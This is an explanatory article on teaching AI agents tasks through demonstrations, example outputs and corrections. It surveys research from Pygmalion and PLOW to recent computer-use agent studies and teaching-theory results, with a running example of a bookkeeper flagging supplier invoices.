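# Teaching AI agents tasks by demonstration and example

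## What it means to give an agent a task by showing

Teaching an AI agent by demonstration means doing a task on a computer, or handing over a finished piece of work, so that the agent can do the same task or a similar one later. An agent is a program that takes a goal from a person and acts on it over many steps, such as opening files, filling in forms or sending messages. Most people direct agents in writing rather than by showing, but researchers have built systems that learn from a user's actions since the 1970s, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic added a record button to their desktop agents.

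Suppose a bookkeeper has ten supplier invoices in a folder. She opens each one, flags some for a manager's approval, renames the files and posts the invoices to a ledger. More invoices will arrive next week, and she would like an agent to handle them.

### Three ways of showing

She could record herself working through the ten. The recording would be a demonstration, a record of someone carrying out a task, which a system uses to carry out the same task or a similar one. She could instead hand over last month's ledger and a folder of properly named files. These are example outputs, finished work that shows what she wants but not the steps that produced it. Or she could let the agent try and then fix what it got wrong. Each fix is a correction, a change to the agent's action or output that the agent may use to infer what she wanted.

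A written instruction such as "Flag anything over £2,500" gives a rule that covers invoices nobody has seen yet, but it leaves out nearly everything else about the job. *Work2Skill* (2026), which describes a system for turning recordings into reusable procedures, gives the example of a person who types "submit my reimbursement" without identifying the internal portal, the receipts to attach or the things to check before submitting. A recording of one reimbursement shows the portal and the receipts. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) compares routine web tasks to muscle memory, because users can do them easily but find that describing them in a prompt takes real mental effort.

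The three ways of showing give the agent different information. A demonstration shows the steps in order, including those that leave no trace in the result, such as looking up a supplier before posting. An example output shows no steps, so the agent can choose its own, which is fine for a file name but riskier for a payment. A correction shows exactly where the agent and the person disagreed, but not how widely the change applies. *ValiAssist* (2026), on a tool that helps instructors check the feedback a language model writes on students' programs, observes that an instructor's revision shows what should change but not when the same change should recur. Similarly, if the bookkeeper moves an electricity bill from "office expenses" to "utilities", she might mean the change to apply to this bill, this supplier or every energy bill the firm receives.

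Demonstration can be combined with other ways of teaching. In robotics, for example, people have long shown a machine a movement and then corrected its attempts. According to *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), this combination gives better performance from less data.

### The software on the receiving end

Most current agents use a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what should follow the text so far. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The text a user then gives the model is called the prompt.

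Examples in a prompt can immediately change what a model does. If the bookkeeper pastes in three old file names with the new name beside each, then adds a fourth old name, the model will usually produce a fourth new name in the same style. This is called in-context learning. The model adapts to the examples in its prompt without its weights changing, and the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

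A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a manual for developers, describes the process as a loop. The model receives a screenshot and replies with one or more actions, such as left-clicking at given coordinates and then typing some text. An ordinary program performs the actions and sends back the results, usually with a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model replies to the user without requesting another action. The sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

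Such an agent has no memory of how this particular firm does its books, and a skill is one way to supply it. A skill is a saved written procedure, sometimes with scripts and files, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and then released as an open standard, a skill is a folder containing a text file with a name, a description and the instructions. The agent starts work with only the names and descriptions in its prompt, and reads a skill's full instructions when its name or description matches the task. This keeps the procedure available after the conversation ends, without changing the model's weights. A skill can hold examples as well as rules, and Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends putting sample inputs and outputs in the file.

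### From Pygmalion to recorded skills

In the foreword to *Watch What I Do*, a book that came out of a 1992 workshop at Apple, Alan Kay names Warren Teitelman's PILOT, from the 1960s, as perhaps the earliest attempt at programming by example. The usual starting point is Pygmalion, which David Canfield Smith completed in 1975. In *Pygmalion*, Smith says he wanted people to show the machine an algorithm concretely instead of describing it abstractly in a programming language. Researchers now call this programming by demonstration, which means building a reusable program from a user's recorded actions. Ordinary users first got a cruder tool, the macro recorder, which saved keystrokes or clicks and played them back. Myers's *Demonstrational Interfaces* finds macro recorders in the Emacs text editor, many spreadsheets and Macintosh utilities. Microsoft then added FlashFill to Excel in 2013. The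 user fills in a few cells of a new column, and FlashFill builds a program that produces the rest. *Low-Code Programming Models* (2022) calls it a seminal case of programming by example, the variant that works from input and output pairs. After OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, putting examples in a prompt became a common way to steer a language model. The recorded skills of 2026 combine these approaches. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* drafts a skill from a workflow that the user performs once on a Mac, and Sood's *Forget prompts* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a similar feature in July.

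(The older literature uses the two names loosely. A group at the 1992 workshop tried to settle the vocabulary and could not fully agree, and many of its members' colleagues treated "by demonstration" and "by example" as synonyms.)

### Four stages

Each of these systems has to capture what the user shows, represent it in a usable form, generalise from it, and execute the result.

Recording a demonstration seems relatively easy. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) records the screen as video at 30 frames a second and logs every mouse and keyboard event. The recorder in *Work2Skill* also saves, when it can, the accessibility tree, which is the operating system's structured list of on-screen controls with their names and roles. In the *Work2Skill* collection, the average demonstration of an everyday office task lasts two minutes and contains 32 actions.

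An agent can learn very little from a raw log. One stretch of the *ShowUI-Aloha* log consists of a left click at position (886, 1068), then separate entries for pressing and releasing the keys G, I, T, H, U and B. Representation turns these entries into steps an agent can use. The software merges the keystrokes into a word, crops the screenshot around the click, and passes the cropped and full images to a model that reads both pictures and text. The model produces two steps, which are to click the search bar in the taskbar and then type "GITHUB" into it. It also writes down its guess at the user's purpose, so inferring intent has already started by this stage. *UI-Mate* (2026) also groups the steps into named subtasks, or subgoals, and lets the user revise them before anything runs.

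Generalisation means deciding which parts of an example are fixed, which vary and by what rule. Systems differ more in this than in anything else. A plain macro recorder does not generalise at all. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) generalises a little. It keeps the sequence of actions as the user recorded it, and a human or agent reviewer confirms which pieces of typed text may safely change on later runs. That would suit a form with the same boxes every time but not the invoices, because a fixed sequence that flags the third, sixth and ninth invoice this week will flag the same positions next week. *Work2Skill* generalises much more. A language model inspects the recording and writes a skill that replaces particular values with descriptions ("the supplier's name on the invoice") and keeps the selection rules, the order of dependent steps and the final checks. *ALLOY* does part of the generalisation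 when a workflow is reused. The user picks a saved workflow and describes in a sentence what is different this time, and the system adapts it.

The agent then has to carry out the procedure on a live screen, which may look different from the recording. At each step, *UI-Mate* gives the agent its progress through the workflow and the recorded steps of the current subtask. The agent uses these to guide its own actions, and reports when a subtask is complete so that the workflow moves on.

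The stages are harder to see when the demonstration is a set of example outputs in a prompt. Pasting in the file names is the capture, and the prompt text is the representation. Generalisation and execution then happen together as the model writes its answer. The bookkeeper has no separate program or skill to read beforehand, so she can find out what rule the model has picked up only by looking at what it produces.

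### One demonstration, many rules

Suppose three of the ten invoices came from a haulage company, Norden Freight. They were for £4,180, £4,650 and £5,300, and Norden gives its customers seven days to pay. The other seven came from small suppliers on thirty-day terms, and the largest was for £1,950. The bookkeeper flagged the three from Norden.

Why did she flag them? The recording contains three clicks on a button, and for the other seven invoices it contains no click at all. She may have flagged the three for their amount, their supplier or their due date. Each of these is a candidate rule, one of the possible tasks consistent with the examples so far, and each reproduces her ten decisions perfectly. Running the agent again on the same ten invoices could not separate them. Next week's post might:

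| New invoice | Rule: over £2,500 | Rule: from Norden Freight | Rule: due within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norden Freight, £640, due in 30 days | no flag | flag | no flag |
| Office furniture, £7,200, due in 30 days | flag | no flag | no flag |
| Window cleaner, £90, due in 3 days | no flag | no flag | flag |

Even the amount rule could be any of 2,230 rules, because every whole-pound cut-off from £1,951 to £4,180 fits what she did. Combinations such as "from Norden and over £3,000" add more. If anything may count as a rule, the demonstration doesn't determine how to treat new cases. Ten further invoices can be flagged or not in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and every one of them fits the recording.

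In machine learning, the version space is the set of candidate rules that fit the examples. In the glossary of *Watch What I Do*, Myers, Smith and colleagues explain why obvious ways of choosing from it fail. The most specific rule is a list of the positive examples already seen, so an agent that adopted it would flag only those three Norden invoices. The most general rule excludes only the negative examples already seen, so an agent that adopted it would flag every new invoice. A system therefore needs another basis for preferring one rule to another, which they call a bias.

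Some tasks are small enough for examples to specify them completely. Myers gives the example of a setting that should toggle between on and off. With two starting states and two possible results for each, there are four possible rules. Showing the change from off to on leaves two of them, "toggle" and "always switch on", and showing the change from on to off leaves one. Few office tasks are this simple. In the introduction to *Watch What I Do*, Allen Cypher considers a user who selects the words "Re: meeting next week" in an email. The user may want the subject line, its first four words, everything but the first word of line three, any subject that starts with "Re:", or any message about that meeting. Even this single selection, which involves no decision, is ambiguous. Where a task branches, such as when an invoice may or may not get a flag, Cypher notes that the reasoning behind the choice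 almost always stays in the user's head.

So the missing information must come from outside the recorded actions. *ValiAssist* sorts some of the older systems by where they get it. FlashFill ranks the programs that fit the examples and picks from the top, while others, such as the data-cleaning tool Wrangler, show previews and let the user choose. A language model ranks the possibilities using what it learned in training about how people usually work. Approval limits by amount are ordinary accounting practice, so a model would probably pick the amount as the criterion. Li and colleagues see this ability to infer an unstated purpose as the main advantage of language models over earlier learners, and they are probably right for conventional tasks.

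But people don't mainly record conventional tasks. *UI-Mate* justifies recording on the grounds that many workflows depend on internal tools, personal conventions and required orders of action that a model does not know. General knowledge is least reliable for these. If the bookkeeper flags Norden because it billed the firm twice last spring, the sensible guess about amounts is wrong, but nothing in her recording shows that.

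## Deciding whether to show, tell or do both

The bookkeeper could settle the Norden question by adding one sentence to her recording: "I flag everything from Norden, because they billed us twice last spring." The sentence covers every future Norden invoice, whatever its amount or due date. The rest of the recording helps the agent find the ledger and name the files, which the sentence doesn't.

### What each one carries

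Showing suits the parts of a job that people do without thinking and so leave out of written instructions. A recording also captures house conventions, such as posting the oldest invoice first, even when nobody at the firm remembers the reason. An example output is usually enough to convey how a finished document should look. One good report shows the fonts, headings and column order, which few people could describe in full. In Li and colleagues' 12-person study of ALLOY, users preferred demonstrating to prompting for exploratory tasks with implicit goals.

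Telling suits reasons, exceptions, scope and prohibitions. A recording doesn't capture the user's reasons, and exceptions are especially hard to show because a recording contains only the cases that happened to come up. *ShowTellArena* (Garg, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), a set of narrated business workflows for testing agents, includes an inbox of customer returns. The handler may refund up to £50 directly if the customer returns the item within 30 days of delivery, and passes larger refunds to finance. Neither limit applies if the item arrived damaged. A narrator could explain these rules in about three sentences, while a silent demonstration would need returns on both sides of each limit, plus damaged items at various prices and times since delivery.

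Prohibitions are even harder to convey by demonstration. The bookkeeper's recording contains no payments, which could mean that the agent must never pay an invoice or only that none was due that day.

People also give vague or incomplete instructions. In *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations*, Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019) asked 58 people to give verbal instructions for tasks that depended on a condition, such as playing different music at different times of day. Eighteen percent of the descriptions left out what to do when the condition was false, even where the task called for it. Of the people who worked without seeing the relevant app, 33% used vague conditions such as "if it is daytime", compared with 9% of those who had a screenshot of it. So it probably helps to write rules with the software open.

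### Why words win on complicated rules

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, compared the two methods directly, using 164 pairs of people. In each pair, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner could see the colours and shapes but not the points. The teacher could see the points, and after each of ten rounds either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Some teachers could also see the learner's colours and shapes, and others could not. These were the learners' mean final scores:

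| | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat didn't help when the teacher and learner saw different things. Teachers who couldn't see the colours made remarks such as "top left corner is the best", which applied to only one round. Demonstrators didn't have this problem, because most of them simply played as well as they could.

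The learners also ended up with different rules. A teacher who collects a pink circle doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or the combination matters. Demonstration learners tended to learn the broad rule that circles are good. Only learners whose chat partners shared their view gave the right weight to the best combination of colour and shape. But many of those partners named the best objects immediately and mentioned much later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

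A follow-up, *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), varied how complicated the rule was. The objects now differed in colour, shape and fill, which made eight kinds, each either good or bad. The easiest rule used one feature, such as "blue is good". A harder one combined two ("filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes"), and the hardest used all three. After ten rounds, the learner in each of 208 pairs said which of the eight kinds were good.

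Language did better than demonstration overall, and its lead grew as the rules became more complex. In the fitted model, the odds of a right answer with language were about a fifth higher for the one-feature rule and about three and a half times as high for the hardest rule. People who learned from demonstrations tended to oversimplify. For example, someone who watched a teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles were good and everything else was bad.

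Sumers and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 284 pairs, to test why. They hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, which badly damaged teaching by language but had little effect on teaching by demonstration. They conclude that language can transmit a rule directly if both people have words for its features, while a demonstration transmits instances from which the learner must work out the rule. The participants' ratings fit this, since demonstrators found the game easy on the two-feature rule and their learners found it hard. Three quarters of the demonstrations simply earned the maximum score, much as the bookkeeper would do her invoices as usual.

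The learners here were people playing a made-up game, and a language model may need fewer hints about office work. But *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern in simulated agents that invented their own ways of communicating, with demonstration working better on easy tasks and language on harder ones. Phrases that only people inside the firm understand are the office equivalent of the hidden colours. "Put it with the Thursday batch" is useless to an agent that has never seen the batch, so pointing at the folder works better.

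### What a demonstration adds to a request

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) reports the most careful test of this on an AI agent. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, 85 tasks in Google Slides. The agent wrote commands for Google's programming interface instead of clicking on a screen, and a program checked the resulting slides. The request was vague in 43 of the tasks (for example, "make this slide look more professional") and precise in the other 42.

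Each task had one demonstration, which the agent received in four formats or not at all. For "Bold the title text and change its font size to 36pt", the flat log was a numbered list of seven clicks and keystrokes. The grouped version put the same seven actions under three named subgoals: select the title, apply bold, set the font size. A fuller version of this added what must be true before and after each subgoal, and marked "36" as a value that could change. The last format was the flat log with a label on each action for its type, such as "shortcut" or "input". The agent tried every task three times in each condition, and passed if it succeeded at least twice. On the vague tasks it did as follows:

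| What the agent received with the request | Tasks passed | Successful runs, of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 76.7% | 102 |
| Flat log | 86.0% | 110 |
| Flat log with type labels | 86.0% | 111 |
| Grouped under subgoals | 90.7% | 115 |
| Grouped, with conditions and marked values | 90.7% | 113 |

On the precise tasks, all five conditions scored between 85.7% and 88.1%, so demonstrations made no overall difference.

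Xing and colleagues used the extra formats as an ablation, removing parts of the full format to find out which ones mattered. Removing the conditions and marked values did not worsen the results, and adding type labels to the flat log did not improve them. They therefore credit the grouping and recommend that recording tools divide their logs into named subgoals.

The evidence that grouping beats a flat log is much weaker than the percentages suggest. With grouping, the agent completed six vague tasks it had failed without help, and failed none it had completed alone. If grouping made no difference, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With the flat log, the agent completed the same six but failed two it had managed alone (making a title and subtitle consistent, and making a slide look professional). Those two tasks account for the whole gap between the flat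 log's 86.0% and grouping's 90.7%. Across all 85 tasks, simple grouping and the flat log gave different outcomes on only four, three of them in favour of grouping. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance 63% of the time. Grouping is still worth doing, since a simple program can do it automatically, but the paper's subtitle, "Hierarchical Structure Beats Flat Action Logs", overstates the evidence.

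The six tasks that the demonstrations rescued, such as adding a blank slide at the end or putting contact information on slide 3, had little to do with taste. On slide 3, the agent had tried to write in a body text box that didn't exist, and the demonstration showed how to insert one. The checks were also loose, and counted a title and subtitle as consistent if they shared any font size and weight, even ones the user wouldn't have chosen. So the experiment is decent evidence that a demonstration helps an agent complete a vaguely described task, but not that the agent does it the way the user wanted.

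Results on some of the precise tasks also changed, even though the average stayed flat. With demonstrations, the agent passed three tasks it had previously failed, but failed two it had passed easily. In those two, the demonstrations contained positions or colours that didn't match the request.

If someone has already written good step-by-step instructions, a recording may be a poor replacement. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 28 Windows tasks, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records. The agents followed steps written either by experts or by a Google model working from a single screen recording of an expert. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.6% of the tasks with the experts' steps and 50.0% with the steps from the recording, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.0% to 53.6%. Two other agents fell by similar amounts, and the remaining two could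 hardly do the tasks either way. Each agent had only one run per task, and the recordings had no log of keystrokes, so a shortcut could easily go missing, but the drops are still large. Reintjes and colleagues tried recordings because writing detailed steps for every customer's workflow takes too much work, which is the best argument for using them.

### Doing both

Showing and telling fail in different cases, so combining them makes sense. PLOW, a system from the mid-2000s, learned each web task from one demonstration with spoken commentary.

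*Going beyond PBD*, by Jung, Allen and colleagues, describes how the commentary helped. When a user said "Let me show you how to find hotels near an address", PLOW treated "an address" as an input that would change from run to run. When they said "Put hotels" while typing the word "hotels", it treated the word as a constant. Speech also supplied the conditions for steps that happen only sometimes. If the user was working through pages of results, PLOW asked when to stop and could handle an answer like "Until the distance is greater than 2 miles".

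In a test reported in *Demonstration of PLOW* (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007), independent evaluators trained 16 people to use PLOW and three other learning systems, then gave them ten new problems and let them choose which system to use. Participants chose PLOW more than half the time, and the tasks it learned received the highest average score. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the spoken commentary contributed, because none of the other systems was a version of PLOW without speech.

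With PUMICE, which Li and colleagues built in 2019 on top of an earlier phone tool called Sugilite, the user first described the task aloud. The system then asked for an explanation or a demonstration of anything it couldn't interpret. Sumers and colleagues suggested in 2020 that teachers should demonstrate first and then correct in words. Either order seems reasonable, though demonstrating first is easier for someone who knows the job but has never had to explain it.

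A demonstration can also clarify a vague instruction. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots, a person says only "Stay away" and then moves the robot away from a table. A language model compares the robot's path with the shortest one between the same two points and expands the command to "Stay away from the table."

Words can indicate how closely to copy a demonstration. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* discusses research in which children copied pointless steps more faithfully when an adult presented the steps as "how we do it" than as a means to an end. The bookkeeper may need to make the same distinction for her agent. If she opens the bank's website halfway through her recording, she could say whether that is a required check or she was just curious about the balance.

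Instructions and demonstrations can also contradict each other. *JEDI* (2026) tested a robot-control model on instructions that gave one order of actions and demonstrations that gave the opposite. The model followed the instructed order in 78.8% of attempts, compared with only 45.0% for a version that kept less of the demonstration. Where the instruction left something open, the model followed the demonstration. This behavior is sensible, but the two ruined slide tasks suggest that users shouldn't assume it, so a user who gives both should say which takes priority.

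She should also get the agent to guess. In Maulsby's *The Turvy Experience*, from the early 1990s, people taught bibliography editing to "Turvy", a simulated agent played by a researcher behind a screen. People became confused when Turvy asked them to point at the features that mattered. Asking them to describe the features often worked, but proposing a guess worked best, and people almost always replied with the right feature. For example, after one user typed the "88" from a publication date, Turvy offered to type "88" in the next entry. The user answered, "No, the last two digits at the end."

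### A procedure for the invoices

The evidence supports roughly the following order of work.

1. Write the request as if for a capable temp who knows the software but not the firm. If the temp would have nothing left to ask, send it and don't record anything. Renaming the files may pass this test, given a pattern and one sample name. The rest of the invoice job doesn't, because the temp would ask where the ledger is, how to post to it and which invoices to flag.

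2. Sort the remaining questions. Record the answers to "where?" and "how?", which here means finding the ledger, looking up the supplier and posting. Write down the answers to "which?", "when?", "why?" and "what must I never do?". If the question is what the result should look like, attach a finished example, such as last month's ledger.

3. Record one ordinary run, and name each stage while doing it: "now I'm checking the supplier", "now I'm posting".

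4. Write the rules with the invoices on screen, and include what happens otherwise. The bookkeeper might write: "Flag every invoice from Norden Freight, even small ones, because they billed us twice last spring. Don't flag anyone else's, however large. Never pay an invoice." The words "however large" matter, because the model would otherwise probably guess at an amount limit.

5. Add that the written rules win if the recording seems to disagree with them.

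6. Before the first real run, ask the agent to state its rule and apply it to a few invoices that would separate the likely misreadings. It should flag the £640 invoice from Norden and leave the £7,200 one for office furniture alone. If it gets either of them wrong, she can correct the rule before the agent touches the ledger.

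## Choosing examples that rule out the wrong task

Some people can recognise which invoices a manager should see but can't list the conditions, so the agent has to learn the rule from examples. How many it needs depends heavily on which ones it gets, and one well-chosen invoice can eliminate more wrong rules than ten ordinary ones.

### Crossing out rules

The Norden invoices are a poor test case for this because all three candidate rules covered the same three invoices. Suppose instead that a colleague of the bookkeeper has the ten invoices below. She flags any invoice over £500, but the agent isn't given that rule.

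| Invoice | Supplier | Amount | Overdue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acme | £900 | yes |
| 2 | Acme | £1,400 | yes |
| 3 | Acme | £150 | no |
| 4 | Birch | £800 | yes |
| 5 | Calder | £200 | yes |
| 6 | Dunmore | £650 | no |
| 7 | Elder | £1,100 | no |
| 8 | Frith | £2,000 | no |
| 9 | Garrow | £90 | no |
| 10 | Hale | £300 | no |

The agent is considering three rules: "over £500", which covers six of the ten, "from Acme", which covers three, and "overdue", which covers four.

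The simplest way to learn is to cross out every rule that disagrees with an example. The colleague starts with invoices 1 and 2, both flagged. All three rules cover both, so the agent crosses nothing out. Then she shows it invoice 4, also flagged, which eliminates "from Acme". Invoice 5 is overdue but she leaves it unflagged, which eliminates "overdue", and only "over £500" remains. (Version-space algebra, which some programming-by-demonstration systems used, applies the same idea to whole programs.)

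When several rules survive, elimination gives the agent no reason to prefer one of them. It also can't recover from a mistake. If the colleague flags invoice 9 by accident, the agent discards all three rules, including the right one.

### Weighing the rules that are left

Bayesian updating handles both problems by giving each rule a probability. The agent starts with a prior for each rule, the probability it gives the rule before seeing any examples. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if the rule were true. It then scales the results to add up to 100%, which gives each rule's posterior probability.

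The likelihood depends on how the colleague chose the examples. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of random choice. In weak sampling, the colleague picks invoices without regard to the rule and then shows whether she would flag each one. Every rule that fits the examples makes them equally likely, so after invoices 1 and 2 each of the three rules still has a probability of one third.

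In strong sampling, she draws at random from the invoices her rule covers. If the rule is "over £500", each of the six has a 1/6 chance, so the likelihood of drawing these two is (1/6)² = 1/36. For "from Acme" it is (1/3)² = 1/9, and for "overdue" it is (1/4)² = 1/16. The priors are equal, so the posteriors stand in the ratio 4 : 16 : 9, or about 14%, 55% and 31%. (This lets her draw the same invoice twice. If she can't, they become 12%, 59% and 29%.)

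| Examples so far | Agent assumes | Over £500 | From Acme | Overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 flagged | weak sampling | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 and 2 flagged | strong sampling | 14% | 55% | 31% |
| 4 flagged as well | weak sampling | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 flagged as well | strong sampling | 23% | 0% | 77% |
| 5 left unflagged | either | 100% | 0% | 0% |

This preference for the narrowest rule that fits is known as the size principle. If the colleague were drawing from everything over £500, it would be a bit of a coincidence for both examples to be overdue Acme invoices. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the principle more often when told explicitly that strong sampling applied, but not consistently.

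Here the principle misleads the agent. The colleague simply took the first two invoices in the folder, but applying the principle lowered the agent's probability for the correct rule to 14%. An agent that assumed weak sampling would have stayed undecided, which was the right response to two uninformative examples.

Which assumption is right depends on the job. A recording of an ordinary run is close to weak sampling, because the invoices arrive regardless of the rule and the person deals with each in turn. A few flagged invoices pulled from an archive are closer to strong sampling. The agent may not be able to tell from the files alone which kind it has, so it helps to add a note such as "these were the first two I came across".

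Probabilities also let the agent allow for mistakes in the examples. Suppose it assumes weak sampling and gives each decision a 5% chance of being a mistake. After all four examples, "over £500" has a probability of about 90% and the other two rules about 5% each. If one of the four was a mistake, later examples can still raise the probability of the right rule.

### The fewest examples that settle it

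The colleague used four examples when one would have been enough. Invoice 6 is over £500, isn't from Acme and isn't overdue, so flagging it eliminates both wrong rules.

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) made this idea precise by defining a teaching sequence for a rule as a series of labelled examples that only that rule fits, out of all the rules under consideration. The teaching dimension of a collection of rules is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest rule in it. For the three invoice rules it is one, since invoice 3 would teach "from Acme" and invoice 5 would teach "overdue".

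Their definition requires a teaching sequence to work on any learner whose final rule fits the examples. This stops the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code, such as "if I show you invoice 7 first, I mean the Acme rule". The requirement is also useful for office work, because a person rarely knows how an agent chooses between rules that fit the examples.

Real agents consider more than three rules. Suppose the agent also allows rules that combine features with "and", such as "over £500 and not overdue". Each of the three features can now be required, forbidden or irrelevant, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules. The colleague's four examples now leave both "over £500" and "over £500 and overdue" possible, because every invoice she flagged was overdue.

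Goldman and Kearns give a method for choosing examples for rules of this kind. The teacher first shows two positive examples that agree on every feature that matters and differ on every feature that doesn't. Invoices 1 and 6 are both over £500, but one is overdue and from Acme and the other is neither, so supplier and lateness can't be part of the rule. Then, for each feature that matters, the teacher changes only that feature of the first positive example to get a negative example. Invoice 9 matches invoice 6 on supplier and lateness but is for only £90, and the colleague leaves it unflagged, which proves that the amount matters. Those three invoices eliminate 26 of the 27 rules.

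An "and" rule that depends on r of n yes-or-no features needs r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if every feature matters. Adding more irrelevant features doesn't raise the number. With ten features there are 59,049 "and" rules, but four examples can still identify any rule that depends on two of them. The hard part is finding two real flagged invoices that differ in every irrelevant feature. Several flagged invoices can replace that pair, as long as each irrelevant feature is present in at least one and absent from at least one.

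Invoices 6 and 9 show that the amount matters, but the cut-off could be anywhere between them. To show that it is £500, the colleague needs an unflagged invoice for £500 and a flagged one for £501. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) uses this kind of threshold to compare ways of learning. With n randomly drawn examples, the learner's error is roughly proportional to 1/n. A learner that chooses its questions can halve the remaining range each time. It would need up to 12 questions to find the right cut-off among the 2,230 that fitted the Norden recording, while a teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples.

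Some rules that look simple are very hard to teach by example. Suppose a firm has 200 suppliers, and the candidate rules are "flag everyone" and, for each supplier, "flag everyone except that supplier". A single unflagged invoice shows that one supplier is exempt, but showing that nobody is exempt takes 200 flagged invoices, one from each supplier, because each eliminates only one possible exception. Goldman and Kearns use a collection like this to show how large the teaching dimension can get, and they prove that removing the "flag everyone" rule reduces it to one. In practice, it is better to say in words that a rule has no exceptions than to show it by example.

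Finding the shortest teaching sequence can be computationally hard. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to minimum set cover, the problem of covering a list of objects with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the objects are the wrong rules, and each example is the set of wrong rules it would eliminate. Repeatedly choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules gets reasonably close to the shortest sequence. A person can do this on paper when there are five or six likely misreadings.

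### How people choose examples when they teach

Random examples can be correct and still teach badly. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone teaching "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit, and a random draw from a fixed list of even numbers is equally likely to produce either. But a learner who saw the first would probably conclude that the rule was "the number 2".

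Shafto and colleagues call the deliberate kind of choice pedagogical sampling. In their model, the teacher picks examples with a probability proportional to

(the learner's probability for the right rule after seeing the examples)^α

where α is a number that measures how strongly the teacher favours helpful examples. At zero the teacher picks at random from everything that fits the rule, and at very high values only the most helpful examples get picked. The learner knows that the teacher is choosing this way and uses it as the likelihood. Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other's, and the model repeats the calculation until neither changes.

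They tested this with a rectangle game. Eighteen students each saw a rectangle on a board and marked points inside or outside it to help somebody guess where it was. When they had two points to place, they put the inside points mostly in the corners (87%, after adjusting for area) and the outside points almost entirely in the band nearest the edge (97%). Goldman and Kearns' optimal sequence for a rectangle uses the same places, with two opposite corners and four points just outside. Most of these students had presumably never heard of a teaching dimension, so people seem to be decent at choosing such examples by instinct when they can see the whole rule.

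People also act differently when an audience needs to learn something. Ho and colleagues had people move around a grid towards a goal worth points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose them two points, and all the participants knew which were which. Half simply did the task, while the other half knew that another person would watch them and then apply the lesson to a new grid. Those doing the task took efficient routes, but those showing it wandered across several safe colours and went back over them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing the task. They still earned just as many points. A standard algorithm for inferring goals from behaviour also learned the rewards better from the showing routes, even though it wasn't designed to learn from deliberate teaching.

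In *Communication in Action* (2020), Ho, Cushman and colleagues gave these routes to new human observers. Seeing a showing route instead of a doing route raised the observers' odds of judging a tile correctly by about half. Telling them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate helped much less, raising the odds by about 14%.

The detours had no penalty in this grid, but at work they take time. Someone who records themselves processing a real afternoon's invoices will probably just do the work, as most of the demonstrators did in Sumers and colleagues' robot game, and ordinary work isn't designed to rule out misreadings.

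### When the agent wrongly assumes a careful teacher

A learner that expects carefully chosen examples draws conclusions from the examples left out. The colleague's first two invoices were both overdue and from Acme. If the agent assumes she chose each one for how clearly it would point to her rule on its own, it will take the absence of invoices 6, 7 and 8 as evidence against the rule "over £500". No other candidate rule covers those three invoices, so they would have been much better choices if that were her rule.

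One pass of the pedagogical calculation, with α set to 1, shows the size of the effect. Invoices 1 and 2 each fit three rules, so either alone would leave a learner one-third sure of the amount rule. Invoice 4 would leave it half sure, and invoices 6, 7 and 8 completely sure. These weights add up to 4.17, so a teacher who means the amount rule would pick invoice 1 with probability 0.33 ÷ 4.17, or 8%, and invoice 2 with the same probability. Each probability rises to 20% if she means "from Acme" and 15% if she means "overdue". Squaring these figures and scaling them to add up to 100% gives posteriors of 9% for the amount rule, 57% for "from Acme" and 34% for "overdue". The amount rule, which is correct, stood at 33% under weak sampling and 14% under strong sampling, so assuming that the colleague chose her examples more carefully than she did has lowered the probability the agent gives to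 the correct rule.

Shafto and colleagues found the same kind of error in people. They asked 28 students to choose three lines from a set of 27 to teach someone how long the lines usually were, and nearly half chose a short one, a medium one and a long one. Another 84 people then saw three lines chosen either by a teacher or at random, and were told, sometimes falsely, which kind they were seeing. Those who saw random lines but believed a teacher had chosen them accepted the narrowest range of new lines. Random lines tend to cluster near the middle of the range, and these people apparently took them to mark its ends.

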